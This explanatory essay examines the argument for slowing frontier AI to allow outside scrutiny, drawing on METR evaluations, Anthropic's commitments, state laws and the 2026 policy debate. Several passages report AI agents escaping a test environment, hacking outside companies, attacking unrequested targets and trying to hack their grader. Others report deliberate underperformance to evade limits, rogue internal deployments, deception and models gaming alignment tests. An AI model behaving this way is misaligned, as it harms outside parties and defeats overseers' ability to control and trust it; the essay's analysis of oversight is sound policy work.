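# Slower Frontier AI as the Price of Oversight: The Argument and Its Critics

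## The claim and the terms it uses

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they largely decide for themselves how much outsiders may see. One proposed remedy is to subject these companies to real outside examination and accept that AI will improve more slowly as a result. Supporters include academics, state legislators and, since 2026, the heads of some of the companies. Opponents answer that delay would mean later cures and lost growth, and that rivals, above all China, would use the time to catch up. The dispute reached national politics in September 2026, when the chief executive of Anthropic called for a slower pace and President Trump dismissed the warnings a day later.

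### Frontier models and capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind laboratory; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Developers first pretrain a model, using enormous computing power to teach it general patterns from a vast body of data. They then train it further to shape its skills and conduct, and test the result. After that, they can sell access to the model, use it in their own research, or both.

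Capability, the "performance" side of the trade-off, means what a model can do, as shown by the tasks it completes. It is separate from conduct, since a model can be very good at breaking into computers and still be unwilling to do so. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft rules from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that regulators measure capability on a single scale. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools results from many tests. The proposal would also keep some tests private so that companies cannot tune their models to them. To evade a limit, a company might still make its model underperform on purpose. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this if they could examine the company's unreleased models, in which case even measuring a slowdown requires considerable scrutiny.

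### Less capable, later, or released later

Talk of "weaker" or "slower" AI conflates outcomes that differ greatly in what society gives up. A society could decide never to build systems above some level of ability. The closest proposal in public debate is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 22, 2025. More than 800 public figures and AI experts had signed it when it came out, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number above 50,000. The signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The ban would be permanent only if those conditions were never met. The researcher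 Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, similarly acknowledged that halting a line of work until it is safe might mean a permanent end to some systems, if they are unsafe by nature.

Far more often, the proposal is to release the same model later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports an example from November 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, the work of getting a model to act as its developers intend. Customers still get all of that model's abilities, but they wait longer for them, and probably for whatever the company builds on top of them.

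A company can also finish a model on schedule but hold back its release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Withholding such a model keeps it from customers, including any who would use it for attacks. But this doesn't necessarily slow the frontier, because the company can still use the model in-house, including for research on its successor.

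A rule can also slow the frontier without making products late. Under one of the AI Futures Project's draft rules, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get a new model before its makers could use it to speed up their own work. The distinction matters because a late release affects patients and businesses, while the danger of AI research running out of control arises inside the company. For this argument, delay means how much later a given level of capability arrives than it otherwise would.

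### Scrutiny, pacing and pauses

Scrutiny, or oversight, is the examination of an AI company by outsiders who can see what it does and, in stronger forms, stop it. One example is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with continuing, employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Their work delays a model only when the company has to wait for them or act on what they find.

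Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without halting it. Anthropic's experimental waiting period is a small example. Lotz reported that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

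A pause is a halt to frontier capability work, either for a set time or until somebody meets a condition. The 2023 open letter, which asked for six months, is the best-known request for a fixed-term pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes the other kind, tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and people who agree with that statement could still disagree completely about how dangerous a capability must be before developers stop.

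In practice, a pacing rule becomes a pause if it is strict enough. Another of the AI Futures Project's ideas is for a government to make AI companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on running existing models for customers. That would leave less for building new models, so progress would slow. Raising the minimum to 100% would make the rule a pause. The choice of word has still mattered a great deal politically. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes part of its success to avoiding the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown".

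### The weak and the strong version

In its weak version, the claim is that delay is a tolerable by-product of oversight. Mowshowitz holds something close to this. He wanted companies to move resources into safety work, and he thought it would be "totally fine" if raw capability then grew a bit more slowly. Supporters of the strong version make delay itself the aim, because it gives institutions time: time for legislators to write rules and for researchers to learn how to control what they are building. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the core of the reasoning. Making the next generation of AI safe takes time, and developers who do not have enough of it at some stage will fail at that stage. He adds that this stays true even if AI systems do most of the safety research, since it still matters how long they have. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic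 but writes there for himself.)

One way to tell which version somebody holds is to ask whether they would still want a slowdown if inspection were instantaneous. A supporter of the weak version could accept full-speed frontier development under oversight, since inspection would no longer delay it. A supporter of the strong version would still want the delay, since legislatures would be no quicker than before.

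Many people between these positions want to develop the ability to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", but leave open whether anyone should use it. This is a conditional form of the strong version, and it commits them to preparing for a delay whose downsides they may never have to accept.

### Four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI companies need outside scrutiny, and they will not supply enough of it themselves.
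2. Adequate scrutiny slows the frontier by some amount.
3. The loss from that delay is smaller than the gain.
4. Rivals do not cancel the gain.

A defender of the weak version has to show that scrutiny is needed, that its gains outweigh its losses, and that the point about rivals holds. The defender does not have to show that scrutiny slows the frontier. That claim is a concession to the other side, and the weak version would be easier to defend if it were false. When the delay is short, it is also easy to show that the gains outweigh the losses, because a large benefit from scrutiny has to outweigh only a few weeks of lost progress.

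The strong version is harder to defend because it requires a real delay, long enough for somebody to make use of it. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal failed on this point, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. The case for a long delay also depends far more on the premise about rivals. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that success probably depends on an international agreement.

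A little notation makes the difference plain. Let *d* be the delay, *G* the gain from scrutiny, *T(d)* whatever society gains from the extra time as such, *L(d)* the loss that delay causes, and *r* the share of the gain that survives what rivals do. The weak version comes to

*r* × *G* > *L(d)*

where *d* is just whatever the inspections happen to cost, and everyone would like it to be zero. The strong version comes to

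*r* × (*G* + *T(d)*) > *L(d)*

and there *d* is something a government or an industry chooses. The trouble is that *r* probably shrinks as *d* grows. It could even turn negative, if a more careless developer took over the lead. Most of the disagreement between people who accept the need for scrutiny is about how fast that happens, and about whether *T(d)* is large.

### From the 2023 letter to November 2026

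Grace wrote in December 2022 that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* covered an open letter published a few months later. Some of the letter's supposed signatories denied any involvement.

By the summer of 2026 the companies were making such requests themselves. Axios reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

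"Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

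The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy captured on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gave the figure as 1,324 on August 2. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) noted that senior people signed. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many leading researchers fear but weak evidence of what the workforce thinks, since people may have had many different reasons for not signing.

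The signatories also disagree with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he does not know whether one will ever be necessary, only that there should be a plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic from outside the companies, thought the letter was too soft. He asked how stronger oversight would solve anything once AI systems were improving themselves, so he was challenging the value of oversight as well as the letter.

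On September 4 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to pace development together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei posted his first essay on September 12, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that they shared his concerns. On September 13 Trump rejected the warnings as exaggerated and spoke of staying ahead of China, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He dismissed the push for regulation again the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. His adviser David Sacks made a different objection, writing that if the companies' unreleased models frighten them, they should slow down and stop pretending that they need permission.

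On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes as formalized self-regulation. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he outlined a federal law and repeated that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Critics who wanted him to go further replied within two days. Lifland wanted AI research paused as soon as possible. In September Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car. After reading the new essay, he changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing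 to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

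## What outside scrutiny of AI companies is meant to achieve

The first premise would be false if AI companies already told the public enough about their work, or if they had good reason to be as careful as the public would like. Supporters of scrutiny doubt that either is true. They also object to a few private companies deciding questions that affect everyone, even if the companies decide them well.

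### What the companies know

A frontier developer holds the test results, the training records and the logs of what its AI agents do on its computers. Outsiders mostly learn what it decides to publish. Anthropic's model cards (the documents that accompany a new model) and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete.

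In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, but it left readers thinking that the company was further from a factor of 2 than its own staff believed.

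Access has also let outsiders dispute a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, is milder. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

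Some of what AI companies know concerns the public directly, but customers cannot learn it by using the released products. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not yet have made such deployments hard to shut down.

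In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons not to require companies to publish everything. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. These reasons seem right, and they support having examiners as well as disclosure rules, because an examiner can read what the public can't and report a conclusion.

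The examiner also has to look at more than finished models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models according to the computing power used to train them. That same year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends enough on AI research or computing. (Dean Ball signed "Pacing the Frontier" and is now at OpenAI.) They would examine the company's activities as a whole, including how it guards its technical secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. They also think the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about how large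 the risks are, in which case an inspection that finds nothing wrong is still useful.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has given outsiders access. It is weak evidence about companies that haven't, though they seem unlikely to be telling the public more than Anthropic is.

### Who pays for caution

A safety measure is worth taking if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost, but a company profits from it only if the company's own share of that harm is greater than the cost. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Society gains far more than the measure costs, but a company that would have borne 5% of the harm spends $100 million to save itself $50 million. Competition makes this worse by raising the company's cost, since customers can go to a rival that didn't wait to take the measure.

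A company in this position will probably be reluctant to bind itself alone, and Anthropic's safety rules give some support to this prediction. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of these rules dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz had already advised readers to treat the third version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

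Amodei also told Calvin that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety by supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, putting strong biological safeguards on its models, holding back Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development can succeed commercially. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

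So the companies do sometimes give something up for the sake of caution. That is consistent with the competition argument, which leads to the prediction that they will be less cautious than the public would choose to be. This prediction is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how cautious a company would have been without rivals.

Outside scrutiny can let competitors believe each other, though it doesn't reduce what a company gives up by being cautious. A company willing to slow down if its rivals did the same needs to know whether they are really doing it, and a press release isn't enough to show that. Amodei accordingly calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and puts them first in his plan. Coordination among companies in democratic countries comes second (some useful forms of it are legally difficult without government support), and coordination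 with authoritarian governments comes third.

### Who decides

Even a company with perfect information and incentives would be making public decisions in private. How much risk of disaster to accept in exchange for faster medical progress is partly a question of values, and engineers have no special authority over it. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that AI companies need to make decisions with the public interest in mind, and that self-regulation is not enough to ensure they do.

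Government involvement does not automatically fix this. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. There was no public proceeding where citizens could learn why the government had blocked a model or why it then relented.

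The industry's preferred alternative has been a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in the summer of 2026, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the comparison leaves out what makes FINRA work. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its work. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI version without a statute or agency behind it would presumably do worse.

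They want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition, and protect personal data. They argue that the agency needs this breadth because AI companies depend on markets that the United States never properly regulated, such as cloud computing, search and the trade in personal data. They call this accumulated neglect "regulatory debt", by analogy with the shortcuts in old software that make every later change more expensive.

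An agency with a mandate from Congress would answer the complaint that private companies are making these decisions better than anything the companies have offered. But it would need experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the government has little technical expertise in this field. Democratic control could also go against supporters of a slowdown. The elected president has rejected one, and Congress might well choose speed if it took charge of the question.

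### Amodei's case for more time

The three arguments so far support the weak version of the claim, in which delay is only a by-product. In his September essay, Amodei goes further and asks for the extra time itself.

Two developments persuaded Amodei. He wrote that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated how those agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published its account in August. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents with greater capabilities and no worse motives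 could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks extra time would have been of little use in 2023 because the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models show the behaviour that worries people, so researchers can study it directly and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. The public would also have longer to deliberate about how to use the technology.

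This explains well enough why a month of research is worth more now than in 2023, but not quite why the slowdown should come now. Next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more, so the same reasoning could justify saving the delay for them. Amodei also has to show that the danger is close, and he uses his two developments to support that claim. Someone who thinks dangerous capability is a decade away could accept everything he says about bacteria and still consider 2026 too early. His case also assumes that researchers given more time can improve safety at a decent rate, which has to be estimated in economic models of delay.

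### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Whether scrutiny works is partly an empirical question, and there is now a fairly detailed case to examine. On November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their work between August 12 and October 29 was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time staff, as Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased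 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

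That last figure bears on the dispute over Anthropic's August wording. A doubling adds 100% to the old rate of progress. If AI supplied 80 of those percentage points, then AI by itself made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The models could therefore be improving twice as fast while AI's contribution was still "not yet" a factor of two. The two statements are compatible, but it took someone with access to compare them.

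The public can't check the work, however. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Anthropic's stated purpose was to avoid accelerating other AI developers. Anyone who wants a slower frontier will find this hard to object to, because publishing a laboratory's best research methods would help its rivals catch up and push on. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much was removed for each purpose.

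A second problem, according to Bot Mutiny, was that Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report this division, along with how much AI research AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic has said that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. For now, the public has the company's figure for the division of computing power, but no outside evaluator has checked it.

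Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the discussion, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. She says the Hugging Face investigation came close enough to this standard that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as her own. The November assessment fell well short, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

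The terms of these reviews have varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions. In the four-company exercise earlier in the year, the companies had no right to approve the final text, but any of them could have left without the public being told, so readers can't know whether other companies began and withdrew.

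### Capture

Critics on the left and right suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would benefit them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or the regulator meant to restrain it. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

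The suspicion has a sound economic basis. A company with billions in revenue can absorb the cost of audits and lawyers that a start-up may not be able to afford, so a burden that falls on both can leave the large company better off. An incumbent can also help write rules that describe what it already does, or back a mild federal law to get rid of stricter state laws.

Critics found something like the last of these in a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It contained some good provisions, but would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin said it would also have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Critics could also point to his September essay, in which he promises that coordinated pacing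 would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competitor outside the leading group could read that as an offer to keep the current leaders ahead.

Defenders reply that the laws passed so far spare small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei cites both laws as examples of protecting smaller firms. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that the thresholds free them from extra burdens. The largest companies also disagree among themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, which suggests he didn't expect to control it.

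Without rules, AI companies would decide everything themselves, so a better response to the risk of regulatory capture is to examine closely who drafted each rule and whom it exempts. Given the evidence from METR, the more serious worry is that inspectors will go easy on companies whose cooperation they need.

### Safety cases and the stamp of approval

Westover (2026) accepts the dangers and wants a slowdown, but his post for the AI Futures Project, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against one popular way of getting it. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the proposed scheme, a company must present a convincing safety case before it deploys a model. If outside auditors find the case unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has met their concerns.

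Westover doubts that anyone can honestly certify that a model is safe today. Researchers don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is in fact safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement calls, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. The companies would then receive certificates and carry on much as before. Vague standards would also let auditors favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

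His other main objection would apply even if auditors could correctly judge every deployment. A company can do harm without deploying anything, for example if spies steal its methods or its unreleased model. A rule that takes effect only when a model is too dangerous to deploy may also come too late. Rivals would find it hard to believe a promise to stop at some unspecified future date, whereas a company that slows down now proves that it means it. The rule might also discourage companies from running risky tests or releasing models at all, which would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do.

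Cotra agrees with much of the diagnosis. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and warns that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the standard tests of alignment. She considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, because companies are not yet making claims precise enough to verify. But she concludes instead that outside groups should investigate open questions as scientists do, and produce evidence that somebody could later use to write standards.

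METR's record offers mixed support for Westover's worry. The group has publicly called Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, so it does not automatically endorse the company's claims. But it agreed that the July models posed a low risk even though it thought they might have crossed a warning threshold, and none of its criticisms obliged the company to stop anything. An anxious reader could take the agreement as approval and overlook the rest.

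What Westover prefers is a set of blunt rules. A law might bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they spend on that research. An inspector could enforce such a rule without deciding whether a model is safe, by checking dates and amounts. Somebody would still have to get into the building to check them. His argument therefore tells against asking examiners for a verdict too early, and leaves the need for examiners where it was. (How much time each kind of rule would cost is a separate matter.)

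### Making examiners independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and that Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors is badly misleading. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR has only the authority Anthropic grants it, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Gyges also criticises METR's size and its ties to AI companies. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts tokens, a form of free access to their models that is worth money. Some of its recent funding came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that drew on a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that during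 the November assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR has published unwelcome findings, and none of this proves that it softened any. But it acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An examiner with a legal right of access would have had less need to protect those relations.

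Supporters can fairly answer that voluntary access was meant as a beginning. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation capacity over five years. That money would partly answer the complaint about staffing, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine.

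State laws are starting to take some of these choices away from the companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks. California's approach seems the better protection, because a developer that hires its own auditor can still look for a lenient one. Banking has gone further, in that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees those banks must pay, and a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. A statute could similarly require AI companies to give examiners access regardless of the findings, and set in advance what examiners may inspect and publish. Such a law would have prevented Anthropic from calling off the check on its computing power halfway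 through.

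## How much delay each kind of oversight causes

The second premise is that adequate scrutiny slows the frontier. Whether it does depends on whether it ties up what a company needs to build its next model, which is researchers, computing power and, increasingly, the help of its best existing model. An examiner who ties up none of these can read files for a year without delaying anything. Some kinds of oversight therefore cause almost no delay, and the number of days written into a rule can differ greatly from the delay it causes.

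### Reports, audits and resident examiners

The lightest duty is to publish safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they intend to manage severe risks. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the main duties cover.

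Neither law stops any work. Outsiders learn what the company says it will do, and they hear within days when something has gone badly wrong, but they can rely only on the company's own account for both.

The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The company has to open its records and answer questions, but it can continue training during the audit. A yearly audit may arrive too late, however. OpenAI planned to release one flagship model in October 2026 and released the next in November, so an annual report could easily describe models the company had already replaced.

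The White House Accord is voluntary but quicker. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably check them against.

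Embedded evaluators learn far more than an annual auditor, and their presence doesn't seem to cause much delay either. METR's small team made very little extra work for a company with thousands of employees. The evaluators' findings cause delay only if someone acts on them.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would combine these duties with harder ones. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five principles:

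1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators get employee-like access.
4. A company waits for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
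5. A company may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: federal law should primarily be a floor, so that states could set stricter rules in most areas, and complying with it should not protect a company from liability for harm. With a floor, the strictest large state would probably determine the pace for every company, since companies are unlikely to build a separate frontier model for each jurisdiction.

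The duty to assess risks could delay training, depending on how a regulator applied it. A company that writes the assessment while its engineers prepare the training run loses no time, but if the assessment is late, the run has to wait. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for a similar rule, under which a developer would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. For now, the rule would mostly mean paperwork, and would cause a serious delay only when the paperwork revealed a problem.

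### Tests before release

Testing before release makes customers wait, because the company can't sell a finished model until examiners report on it. The examiners learn what the model can do and how it behaves under pressure, which they couldn't learn from a framework or the company's records. Frontier development hardly slows, since the company's own researchers can usually keep using the model, and the gap between what the company has and what the public can see widens.

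OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra gives some idea of how long customers wait when a model fails its tests, although OpenAI ran the tests itself. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said on September 28 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company shelved an October release and that the tests had also found more deception. By November 17 a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. Customers therefore waited roughly two to six weeks longer for a new flagship.

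Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one model. This delay is more unusual because it affects Anthropic's own researchers as well as its customers.

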